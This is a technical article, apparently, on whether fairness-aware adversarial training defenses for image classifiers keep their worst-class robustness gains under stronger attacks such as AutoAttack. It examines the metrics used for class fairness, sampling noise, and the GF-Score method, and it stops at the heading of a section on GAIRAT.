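# Whether fairness-aware adversarial defenses keep their gains under strong attacks

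## Class-wise robustness and the attacks that measure it

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Image classifiers with ordinary training have almost no defense against such inputs. The standard defense is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images as well as, or instead of, the originals. This raises robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack, but very unevenly across classes. Under attack, a model may correctly classify two thirds of car images but fewer than a fifth of cat images. Researchers call evenness across classes robust fairness, where the classes are object categories, not demographic groups.

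Since about 2021, a number of defenses have aimed to improve robustness on the weakest class, and the papers proposing them mostly report success. The reported gains depend heavily on the attack used to measure them, the model checkpoint tested, and the baseline used for comparison.

### Two ways to train, and the gap they leave

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. An attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$ as long as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, meaning that no color value changes by more than $\epsilon$. The standard limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Computers store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight steps, about three percent of the range.

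Standard adversarial training, or PGD-AT, solves a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and CE is cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation of each training image that most increases this loss. The outer minimization trains the model to classify the perturbed images correctly.

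TRADES, the other common baseline, splits the loss in two:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big( \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big) \Big)$$

The cross-entropy term rewards accuracy on clean images. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) penalizes any change in the model's output under attack, even if the original output was wrong. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured TRADES at several values of $\beta$ on CIFAR-10. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 87.8% to 82.0%, but raised average robust accuracy from 43.7% to 49.8% and worst-class robust accuracy from 16.0% to 21.3%.

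Both formulas add up losses over images and have no term for classes, so a model that does very well on cars and badly on cats can score as well as one that does adequately on both.

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. It reached 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy on "automobile", but only 65% and 17% on "cat". A model with ordinary training has no such gap under attack because its robust accuracy is zero in every class. Adversarial training helped the classes unequally, cutting robust error by 65.7 points on cars and 17.3 points on cats.

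CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in each class, so a shortage of cat images cannot explain the differences in robustness between classes. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found such differences on several balanced datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, different architectures struggled with mostly the same classes, and changing the optimizer or learning-rate schedule barely changed the pattern. They attribute the pattern to the data, particularly to classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs.

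The two papers differ slightly on how much of the gap between classes comes from adversarial training. Xu and colleagues treat the gap as negligible in ordinary models, while Benz and colleagues find that it already exists there and that adversarial training widens it. Xu and colleagues' own numbers fit the second account. Their ordinary model had a clean error of 11.3% on cats and 1.8% on cars, and after adversarial training the errors were 34.8% and 6.1%. The difference between the two classes tripled from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but the ratio of their errors changed little.

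Average robustness does not show these differences between classes, and an attacker can target the weakest class. If a driving system is least robust on pedestrians, high robustness on trucks does little to reduce the danger to them.

### The attacks, from weak to strong

Every attack in common use searches the permitted range for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify the input. Attacks differ in their search method and in how much computation they use.

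The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes whether raising or lowering each color value would increase the loss, then moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction in a single step: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. This works well if the loss is nearly linear around the image, but the step can overshoot where the loss curves.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead, usually from a random starting point:

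$$x^{t+1} = P\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and the projection $P$ pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. PGD-AT also uses PGD as its inner search. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) trace PGD's known weaknesses in evaluation to three causes. The step size is fixed, the procedure does not adapt to the number of steps available or to the progress of the search, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish when the model is very confident.

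The CW attack, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, replaces that loss. Write $z_i$ for the model's raw score for class $i$ (its logit). The attack maximizes

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i,$$

the margin by which the strongest wrong class beats the correct one. The value turns positive exactly when the model errs, so the search pushes directly on the decision. The choice of loss is no detail. Over 43 defended models, Croce and Hein found that a well-tuned PGD left 54.8% of images standing on average with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the CW loss.

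AutoAttack, their own proposal, is a set of four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune it for each new defense:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. The step starts large and halves whenever too few recent steps have raised the loss or the best value has stopped improving; the search then resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search toward each of nine wrong classes in turn. It uses a margin loss divided by a difference between other logits, so that rescaling all the logits has no effect on it.
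- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, again for nine target classes. The attack succeeds if that perturbation falls within the limit.
- **Square Attack** needs no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Different attacks succeed on different images, so the combined robust accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, a 2020 defense by Xiao and colleagues had 40.0% robust accuracy under APGD-CE, 32.3% under targeted APGD-DLR, 79.3% under FAB and 20.4% under Square Attack. Its combined robust accuracy was 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had reported.

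Adaptive auto attack (A3) is designed to be equally reliable with less computation. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) noticed that successful attacks on a given model tend to start from similar directions in its output space. A3 records the directions that worked in a first round and draws later starting points near them. It also sorts the images by loss before each round and drops a growing share of those that look hardest to break, leaving more computation for the rest. A3 gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every one of nearly 50 defended models, by about 0.1 point on average, with roughly a tenth of the forward passes.

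The same two models look quite different depending on where one stops in this sequence. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, measured a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under four of the attacks (all figures in percent):

| Attack | PGD-AT, average | PGD-AT, worst class | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
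| None (clean images) | 84.0 | 63.9 | 81.5 | 67.6 |
| FGSM | 56.7 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 36.6 |
| PGD | 49.3 | 21.0 | 51.8 | 30.4 |
| CW | 49.0 | 19.9 | 49.2 | 27.1 |
| AutoAttack | 46.4 | 16.8 | 48.2 | 25.9 |

PGD-AT's accuracy is about ten points lower under AutoAttack than under FGSM, both on average and in its worst class. In the worst class, that drop is more than a third of the accuracy under FGSM.

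### Why every figure is an upper bound

An image is truly robust for a model if the model classifies it correctly and no perturbation within the limit changes that. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, since anyone can check the perturbation it found, but a failed attack leaves the question open because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. Testing every perturbation is infeasible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, each of which can take up to 17 permitted values even in whole steps.

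Measured robust accuracy equals true robust accuracy plus the share of all images that are breakable but that the attack failed to break. That share is never negative, so every measurement is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The same holds for each class, so the lowest measured class accuracy is also an upper bound on the true lowest class accuracy. When several attacks have been run on one model, the lowest result is the most informative.

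AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since the A3 figures are slightly lower. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim it was the ultimate attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, therefore lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). An adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs for a particular defense, can lower the bound further.

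Weak attacks can rank defenses in the wrong order because they overstate some models' robustness more than others'. Croce and Hein list a reported robust accuracy of 60.6% for Feature Scatter, a 2019 defense by Zhang and Wang, and 47.0% for the PGD-AT model of Madry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack the figures are 36.6% and 44.0%, so Feature Scatter goes from 13.6 points ahead to 7.4 points behind. Better step sizes alone would not have exposed this, because APGD-CE still left Feature Scatter at 64.4%. The targeted version of APGD, which uses the DLR loss instead of cross-entropy, reduced it to 37.3%. Of the 49 models in that evaluation, 13 scored more than ten points below their published figures, and eight scored more than thirty points below.

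For defenses that target the worst class, the quantity of interest is the worst-class gain, the defense's worst-class robust accuracy minus the baseline's under the same attack. A gain is a difference between two upper bounds, and such a difference bounds nothing. Let $s_D$ be the overstatement for the defense and $s_B$ the overstatement for the baseline. Then

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + (s_D - s_B).$$

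The bracket can be positive or negative. An attack that suits the baseline better than the defense inflates the gain, and one that suits the defense better hides part of it. An invented example shows the possibilities, with worst-class robust accuracy in percent:

| | PGD | AutoAttack | Gain under PGD | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 25 | | |
| Defense A | 34 | 32 | +4 | +7 |
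| Defense B | 38 | 28 | +8 | +3 |
| Defense C | 36 | 22 | +6 | −3 |

As expected, all four models have lower worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. The drop is two points for Defense A, five for the baseline, ten for B, and fourteen for C. A's gain over the baseline therefore grows, B's shrinks, and C's six-point gain becomes a three-point loss. Among the defenses, B ranks first and A last under PGD, but A ranks first under AutoAttack. The worst class may also differ between the two attacks, in which case the two gains are measured on different images.

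A defense's gain in worst-class accuracy can shrink, grow or become a loss when the attack changes. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, with TRADES as the baseline, the gain from CFA (a defense that calibrates training class by class) falls from 2.9 points under PGD to 0.8 under AutoAttack. The gain from Xu and colleagues' Fair Robust Learning (FRL) rises from 1.3 to 2.2. Fair-ARD, which trains a small model under a robust teacher, beats TRADES by 1.2 points under CW but trails it by 0.8 under AutoAttack. Differences this small may be noise, since worst-class figures fluctuate from run to run.

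### What a gain can mean

A worst-class gain has three possible interpretations. One is that it may reflect real robustness, meaning that the weakest class has become harder to attack, the improvement persists under the strongest attacks tried so far, and the other classes have lost little performance.

A gain in worst-class robustness may come with a loss in average robustness. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, WAT, a defense that trains for the worst class, raised that class's robustness from 21.3% to 28.6%, while the average fell from 49.8% to 46.3%. If the same class is worst in both models, the other nine lost close to five points each on average. The gain is real for that class, and a user who cares mainly about it may accept the trade, but the model did not become more robust overall.

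The gain may instead be an artifact of the evaluation. A weak attack can produce a false gain, as with Defense C above. So can a lucky choice of checkpoint (the saved state of the model at one point in training), because worst-class accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch. A poor baseline produces a false gain most easily. Based on Lee and colleagues' results, comparing a defense with TRADES at $\beta = 1$ rather than $\beta = 6$ would add more than five points to its worst-class gain, even though the defense is unchanged.

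More than one of these explanations can apply to the same reported gain. An eight-point gain might consist of three points of added robustness, two points taken from other classes, and three points that a stronger attack would remove. Separating them requires testing several defenses under the same strong attack, reporting both average and worst-class robustness, and having some control over checkpoints and baselines.

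### Two studies that re-ran the defenses

Lee and colleagues compared FRL, CFA, WAT and Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) with the TRADES baseline and with their own method, DAFA, which shifts training effort between classes that resemble each other. They used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and STL-10 (ten classes with far fewer training images), and they measured robustness with A3. They trained each method with three random seeds and averaged the results over the last five epochs of each run. Each score is therefore a mean over fifteen models, so a single lucky checkpoint has little effect on it.

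The DAFA paper evaluates rival methods using their original code and training schedules. For CFA, BAT and WAT, it averages five checkpoints after the second drop in learning rate. For FRL, it instead fine-tunes the published pretrained model, a close variant of ResNet-18, for 40 epochs and reports the results with the highest worst-class robust accuracy. If anything, this favors FRL. An appendix also compares the methods with DAFA and TRADES retrained in each rival's setting, and with every method in a common setting. On CIFAR-10, TRADES was fairly stable across the rivals' settings, with worst-class robust accuracy between 20.4% and 21.5%.

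In June 2025, Zhao and colleagues covered more defenses and more attacks. They tested the four rivals above, DAFA, Fair-ARD and their own method, ABSLD, on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-v2, a lighter network. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 20 steps of 2/255, CW with 30 steps of 2/255, and AutoAttack, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The 20 PGD steps add up to 40/255, which is more than the full permitted range of 16/255, so this is a reasonable PGD test, though it still uses a fixed step size.

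Their design does less to control for chance. They tested one checkpoint per method, the one with the highest mean of average and worst-class robustness, and their tables report no spread over seeds. The same selection rule applies to every method, but it favors any model that happened to score well at one checkpoint. ABSLD also learns from a larger robust teacher network over 300 epochs, so its lead over methods without a teacher combines the effects of the fairness technique and the teacher.

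A few entries deserve caution. CFA on MobileNet-v2 has an average robust accuracy of 50.7% under AutoAttack and 48.6% under CW, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. Both figures are upper bounds on the model's true robust accuracy, so the AutoAttack figure is too high, whatever the cause. Fair-ARD's average and worst-class accuracies under PGD are identical to the second decimal on two different networks, which looks like a copying error.

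Both groups have a stake in the comparison, since each proposed one of the competing methods and found its own best for the worst class on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues report 30.5% for DAFA, and Zhao and colleagues report 31.0% for ABSLD. The two studies also rank DAFA and WAT differently. Lee and colleagues put DAFA two points ahead, while Zhao and colleagues put WAT half a point ahead under AutoAttack.

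The larger disagreement is about the baseline. For TRADES on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Lee and colleagues report a worst-class robust accuracy of 21.3%, while Zhao and colleagues report 25.9%. Lee and colleagues' average is higher, however, at 49.8% against 48.2%. A3 and AutoAttack usually agree to within a fraction of a point, so the attack can hardly explain these differences. Checkpoint choice and training details are more likely causes. The 4.6-point gap in worst-class accuracy is larger than the gain over TRADES that Zhao and colleagues found for FRL, CFA, WAT or DAFA under AutoAttack.

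## How class fairness is scored and how noisy the scores are

Testing a defended model gives a robust accuracy for each class, which means ten numbers on CIFAR-10 and a hundred on CIFAR-100. Papers on robust fairness summarize these numbers with one or two metrics. At least eight such metrics are in use, and the choice of metric can change which of two models is rated fairer. These metrics are also noisier than average accuracy because a test set has few images of each class.

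### The measures

Here $a_k$ is the robust accuracy of class $k$ under a given attack, $c_k$ is its clean accuracy, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\bar a$ is the average of the $a_k$.

Worst-class robust accuracy, $\min_k a_k$, is easy to interpret but leaves out every other class. It does not show whether a second class is almost as weak or whether the rest have lost ten points each.

On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy is often 1% or 2%, so Zhao and colleagues report the average over the worst 10% of classes, which is the ten weakest. This average is steadier, but it can hide a class with no robustness, since nine classes at 5% and one at zero average 4.5%. On a dataset with ten classes, the two measures are the same.

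Worst-class boundary error is $\max_k (c_k - a_k)$, where $c_k - a_k$ is the share of class $k$'s images that the model gets right when they are clean and wrong under attack. The measure leaves out images the model gets wrong even when clean, so a model can lower its boundary error by making more mistakes on clean images.

The standard deviation measures spread over all classes:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(a_k-\bar a)^2}$$

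Some authors divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$ when computing the standard deviation, which raises the result by 5% for ten classes. Others report its square, called class-wise variance. The standard deviation does not depend on the overall level of accuracy, so a model with 5% robust accuracy in every class gets a perfect score of zero.

The normalized standard deviation (NSD) is $\mathrm{SD}/\bar a$. A lower NSD can come from a smaller spread or a higher average, and the score alone doesn't show which.

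The best-to-worst gap, $\max_k a_k - \min_k a_k$, and ratio, $\max_k a_k / \min_k a_k$, use only two classes. Both measures improve when the best class gets worse.

The last measure, ρ, compares a defense with a baseline. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, proposed it because they wanted one number for the gain in the worst class and the cost to the average. With $w$ for worst-class accuracy, $D$ for the defense and $B$ for the baseline,

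$$\rho = \frac{w_D - w_B}{w_B} - \frac{\bar a_B - \bar a_D}{\bar a_B}.$$

This score is the relative gain in the worst class minus the relative drop in the average. It doesn't show the absolute size of either change, and both terms depend on the baseline.

### Two models in opposite order

The following two models are invented. All accuracies are in percent.

| Class | G, clean | G, attacked | H, clean | H, attacked |
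|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 88 | 58 | 74 | 46 |
| automobile | 94 | 68 | 80 | 52 |
| bird | 72 | 38 | 66 | 38 |
| cat | 64 | 26 | 50 | 24 |
| deer | 78 | 36 | 70 | 36 |
| dog | 72 | 40 | 60 | 34 |
| frog | 90 | 52 | 74 | 44 |
| horse | 86 | 56 | 74 | 46 |
| ship | 92 | 62 | 80 | 50 |
| truck | 90 | 64 | 78 | 50 |

Under attack, H is worse than G in eight classes and equal to it in the other two. On clean images, H is worse in every class. Nobody would choose H, but it scores better than G on five of the nine measures below.

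| Measure | G | H | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy | 50.0 | 42.0 | G |
| Worst class | 26 | 24 | G |
| Worst 10% of classes | 26 | 24 | G |
| ρ, with G as the baseline | 0 | −0.24 | G |
| Worst-class boundary error | 42 | 34 | H |
| Standard deviation | 13.4 | 8.4 | H |
| NSD | 0.267 | 0.200 | H |
| Best-to-worst gap | 42 | 28 | H |
| Best-to-worst ratio | 2.62 | 2.17 | H |

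H is more even across classes only because its strong classes are weaker. The worst class can also depend on the metric. Cat has the lowest robust accuracy in both models, while deer has the largest boundary error.

Something similar happens with real defenses. Li and Liu compared WAT with cost-sensitive learning, an older technique that Benz and colleagues had applied to adversarial training. Under the CW attack on CIFAR-10, class-wise variance was 0.0027 for cost-sensitive learning and 0.0147 for WAT (standard deviations of 5.2 and 12.1 points). Yet WAT was more accurate both in its worst class (33.3% against 31.3%) and on average (47.6% against 41.6%). Li and Liu conclude that variance is a poor measure. This conclusion favors their own method, but these results support it. NSD would rank the two defenses in the same order as variance, at about 0.12 for cost-sensitive learning and 0.25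 for WAT.

### What NSD adds to the spread

If model G loses ten points of accuracy on every class, the spread stays at 13.4 points, but the average falls from 50 to 40 and NSD rises from 0.267 to 0.334. NSD therefore tends to rise under a stronger attack even if the attack lowers accuracy equally on every class. Whether that counts as less fair is a matter of judgment, since the same gap is proportionally larger when accuracies are low.

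Multiplying a published NSD by the average accuracy gives the standard deviation. For TRADES on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Zhao and colleagues report an NSD of 0.301 under PGD and 0.350 under AutoAttack. The standard deviation is 0.301 × 51.78 ≈ 15.6 points under PGD and 0.350 × 48.17 ≈ 16.9 points under AutoAttack. NSD is 16% higher under AutoAttack, and about half of that increase comes from the lower average accuracy.

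The same calculation for four of their models under AutoAttack gives:

| Method | Average (%) | Worst class (%) | NSD | Recovered SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.17 | 25.9 | 0.350 | 16.9 |
| BAT | 48.18 | 20.7 | 0.341 | 16.4 |
| WAT | 45.97 | 29.5 | 0.276 | 12.7 |
| ABSLD | 50.25 | 31.0 | 0.256 | 12.9 |

BAT and TRADES have nearly the same average, and BAT has the better NSD even though it scores five points lower in its worst class. ABSLD has a better NSD than WAT only because its average is higher, since its classes are spread very slightly wider.

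Li and Liu's own TRADES model provides a check on the recovered values. Its variances of 0.0250 under PGD with 100 steps and 0.0278 under AutoAttack correspond to standard deviations of 15.8 and 16.7 points, within 0.2 points of those values. Its average accuracies are also within half a point of Zhao and colleagues', but its worst-class accuracies are 25.2% and 21.7%, compared with their 30.4% and 25.9%. Two training runs of the same method can therefore have nearly the same average and spread but differ by four or five points in worst-class accuracy.

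### Checking ρ

Lee and colleagues use ρ for their comparison, but the formula in their appendix reverses the sign of the second numerator. It subtracts the relative change in average accuracy, $(\bar a_D - \bar a_B)/\bar a_B$, whereas Li and Liu subtract the relative drop. As printed, the formula gives a defense a higher score for losing average accuracy.

The values in their CIFAR-10 table follow the original definition all the same. WAT's rise in the worst class is a relative gain of 0.34, and its fall in the average is a relative loss of 0.07. The table gives ρ = 0.27, which is 0.34 − 0.07. The other four rows agree:

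| Method | Relative change, worst class | Relative change, average | ρ in the table | ρ by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | +0.213 | −0.103 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| CFA | +0.296 | +0.020 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| BAT | −0.164 | −0.079 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| WAT | +0.340 | −0.070 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| DAFA | +0.433 | −0.015 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

So the mistake is in the printed formula, and the published scores don't need correcting. Anyone who recomputed the scores from it would rank WAT and FRL above CFA, the only one of the five that raised the average.

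A more serious problem is that even a correct ρ lets a small gain in the worst class offset a large loss in the average. Against Lee and colleagues' TRADES baseline on CIFAR-10, one point in the worst class offsets a loss of $49.80/21.31 \approx 2.3$ points in the average. On CIFAR-100, where the baseline has 1.33% in its worst class and 25.60% on average, one point offsets a loss of 19 points, or three quarters of the baseline's average robustness.

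This is why raising worst-class accuracy from 1.33% to 2.33% on CIFAR-100 gives DAFA a ρ of 0.73, while a rise of more than nine points on CIFAR-10 gives it only 0.42. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so the larger score comes from about one more correctly classified image. ρ is almost uninformative when worst-class accuracy is this close to zero. In Li and Liu's CIFAR-100 results, the reweighting version of FRL has a ρ of 0.900 under CW because its worst-class accuracy is 2% and the baseline's is 1%. Under AutoAttack, both are 1% and its ρ is −0.105.

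### Sampling error in one class

A measured class accuracy is a proportion of $n$ test images. If those images are a random sample of all the images the class could contain, the standard error of an accuracy $a$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 30%, the common test sets give:

| Dataset | Test images per class | Value of one image (points) | Standard error (points) |
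|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| STL-10 | 800 | 0.125 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 2 | 6.5 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a worst-class accuracy of 30% on CIFAR-10 has an interval of about 27% to 33%. Average accuracy over all 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

Even average scores are noisy enough to change the order of models with similar scores. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) used AutoAttack to rank RobustBench models on a random 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images, and repeated this 100 times. Agreement with the ranking on all the images averaged 0.907, where 1 is a perfect match.

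A gain is the difference between two accuracies, so its standard error depends on the errors of both. If two models have independent errors of 1.4 points, the error of their difference is about 2 points. But researchers test a defense and its baseline on the same images, so part of the error usually cancels. Suppose that among 1,000 cat images, only the defense withstands the attack on 90 and only the baseline does on 60. The gain is 3 points, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{90+60}/1000$, or 1.2 points. Class accuracies do not give those two counts, so a reader of the published tables can only say that the standard error of a CIFAR-10 worst-class gain is probably between one and two points.

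Training also adds noise. Across their fifteen TRADES models on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues report a spread of ±1.19 points in worst-class accuracy and ±0.18 in average accuracy. All fifteen were tested on the same images, so this spread is in addition to the sampling error. Averaging over more runs and epochs reduces the training noise but not the sampling error that comes from having a limited number of cat images.

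By this standard, a nine-point gain on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the noise, but a one-point gain is not. On CIFAR-100, nearly every published difference in accuracy on the single worst class is too small to interpret.

### The bias of a minimum

Noise also pushes the lowest class accuracy in a particular direction. Each measured accuracy is equally likely to come out a little high or a little low, but the minimum picks out whichever class was unlucky. On average, the measured minimum is therefore at or below the true one:

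$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k a_k\big] \le \min_k \mathbb{E}[a_k].$$

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows by proof or simulation that the usual summaries of group differences, including the gap, the ratio and the variance, all exaggerate the true disparity on average. Its groups are demographic, but the same statistics apply to object classes.

If ten classes all have a true robust accuracy of 30% and 1,000 test images each, the expected lowest measured accuracy is about 27.8% and the expected highest is about 32.2%, so a perfectly fair model would show a gap of more than four points. With 100 such classes and 100 images each, the expected lowest falls to about 18.5% and the gap grows to about 23 points.

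The bias depends on how many classes are nearly tied for the lowest accuracy. If cat is clearly the weakest class, as in most baselines on CIFAR-10, the bias is close to zero. If a defense raises cat's true accuracy to 30%, level with bird, deer and dog, the expected minimum of the four measured accuracies is about 28.5%, so the measured gain is about 1.5 points too small. Sampling noise therefore makes the most successful defenses look slightly worse than they are. Picking the best of many checkpoints on the test set has the opposite effect.

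Identifying the worst class on half of the test images and measuring its accuracy on the other half can avoid this bias. Any bad luck that made the class look worst on the first half then doesn't affect its measured accuracy, but the standard error is larger.

The variance between groups can be corrected exactly. Lum and colleagues show that its expected value equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. The correction is to subtract that average and replace any negative result with zero. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces this method to the statistician William Cochran in 1954. Lum and colleagues also warn that the bootstrap, the common method of estimating uncertainty by redrawing the test data many times, adds more sampling noise with each redraw. Their estimator therefore subtracts a second correction.

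The correction is small on these image datasets. For TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, sampling noise accounts for about 2 of the 285 squared points of variance. On CIFAR-100, the correction would lower the standard deviation from about 17.8 to 17.4 points. The standard deviation is therefore much steadier than the minimum, although it measures something less useful.

The identity of the worst class is also uncertain. If the true accuracies of cat and deer are 27% and 29%, a test on 1,000 images of each will rank them in the wrong order about one time in six. Changing the attack can change which class is actually worst. If cat falls from 27% under PGD to 25% under AutoAttack and deer falls from 29% to 22%, worst-class accuracy drops five points, although cat lost two and deer lost seven. A defense can have the same effect. If it raises cat from 21% to 33% and lowers deer from 34% to 30%,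 worst-class accuracy rises nine points, even though cat gained twelve and deer lost four. Listing the accuracy of every class avoids this confusion.

### GF-Score: disparity without attacks

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, published in April 2026, proposed scoring class disparity without running an attack. Their method splits up the GREAT Score of Li and colleagues by class. A generative model, which is a network that produces synthetic images, supplies labeled pictures. The classifier then assigns each picture a confidence between 0 and 1 for every class. If $f_y$ is the confidence in the correct class, the picture scores

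$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{f_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x),\ 0\Big\}.$$

A wrong answer scores zero, and the highest possible score is $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$. Li and colleagues present $g$ as a certified lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The size of the perturbation here is its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all color values. The GREAT Score is the average of $g$ over all the generated pictures. Shah and colleagues average it within each class, which gives a class score $\Omega_k$, and they summarize the class scores with four indices:

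- The Robustness Disparity Index (RDI) is the best class score minus the worst.
- The Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient (NRGC) applies the economists' measure of income inequality, $\sum_{i,j}|\Omega_i-\Omega_j| \,/\, (2K^2\bar\Omega)$. It is zero when all classes are equal.
- Worst-Case Class Robustness (WCR) is the lowest class score.
- FP-GREAT is the average class score minus a penalty, $\bar\Omega - \lambda\,\mathrm{RDI}$, with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the experiments.

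These measures are the gap, a measure related to NSD, the minimum and a mixture, so they have the weaknesses already described. The Gini formula gives 0.15 for model G and 0.11 for model H on the invented accuracies above, so the worse model, H, again looks fairer.

Shah and colleagues scored 22 models from RobustBench, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 models use general robust training methods and don't include FRL, BAT, CFA, WAT or DAFA. Cat had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 and dog in the other four. With 1,000 samples per class, the error bound on each class score is 0.069 at 95% confidence, so two scores must differ by 0.138 to be clearly separated. The largest gap between the weakest and next weakest class in any CIFAR-10 model is 0.118. The bound is conservative and the pattern across models is probably real, but in the four models where dog scored lowest, cat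 was within 0.015 of it, so those four results mean little.

They also report that more robust models have larger disparities. Across the 17 models, RDI does rise with the overall score (correlation about 0.9), but NRGC, calculated from the same table, falls (correlation about −0.8). Wu2020, which they single out as the fairest model by RDI, has a small gap because all its class scores are low, from 0.047 to 0.158. Relative to their size, its scores vary more than those of Augustin2020, which has the largest gap. The data therefore show a conflict between robustness and fairness when inequality is measured in absolute terms, but not when it is measured in relative terms.

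The certificate's formula uses only the classifier's outputs on the generated images, which do not determine how the classifier behaves on nearby images. Two classifiers can give identical outputs on all the generated images, and so get the same score, even if one of them fails after a tiny change to those images. The bound can hold only if the classifier is also smooth enough around the generated images, which the method does not test.

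Overconfidence raises the score for the same reason. A classifier's logits are divided by a number called the temperature before they become confidences. Changing the temperature never changes which class is predicted, so it cannot affect the true robustness. But increasing it from 1 to 2.70 lowered Augustin2020's overall score from 0.488 to 0.304 and raised Gowal2020's from 0.111 to 0.207.

Li and colleagues set the temperature using CW attacks. Shah and colleagues instead choose the temperature at which ranking the models by score best matches ranking them by clean accuracy. With this temperature, the ranking of the CIFAR-10 models has a rank correlation of 0.871 with RobustBench, compared with 0.662 before the adjustment and 0.897 with Li and colleagues' attack-based version. This method relies on clean accuracy and robustness rising together, which Shah and colleagues expect within a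 family of defenses but not across very different architectures. The two can move in opposite directions even within a family. In Lee and colleagues' TRADES runs, a larger β lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness.

Even a valid bound would provide little information about class accuracies under AutoAttack, because it applies to an average distance, while robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly under perturbations up to a fixed size. If every image in one class withstands perturbations up to exactly 0.3, and in another class half the images withstand perturbations up to 0.6 and half withstand none, both classes average 0.3. At a limit of 0.5, however, robust accuracy is zero in the first class and 50% in the second.

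GREAT Score also uses a different norm from the attacks on fairness-aware defenses. At the usual limit of 8/255 per color value, those attacks can reach an $\ell_2$ size of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$ on a CIFAR-10 image. The highest possible GREAT Score is 1.25, so it could not certify any image against the full range of those attacks. The five ImageNet models have the same mismatch, because RobustBench ranks them under the $\ell_\infty$ limit. The rank correlations with RobustBench compare whole models, so they don't show whether the class scores for cats, dogs and deer would fall in the same order as under AutoAttack.

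## GAIRAT: an example-reweighting defense whose gain disappeared

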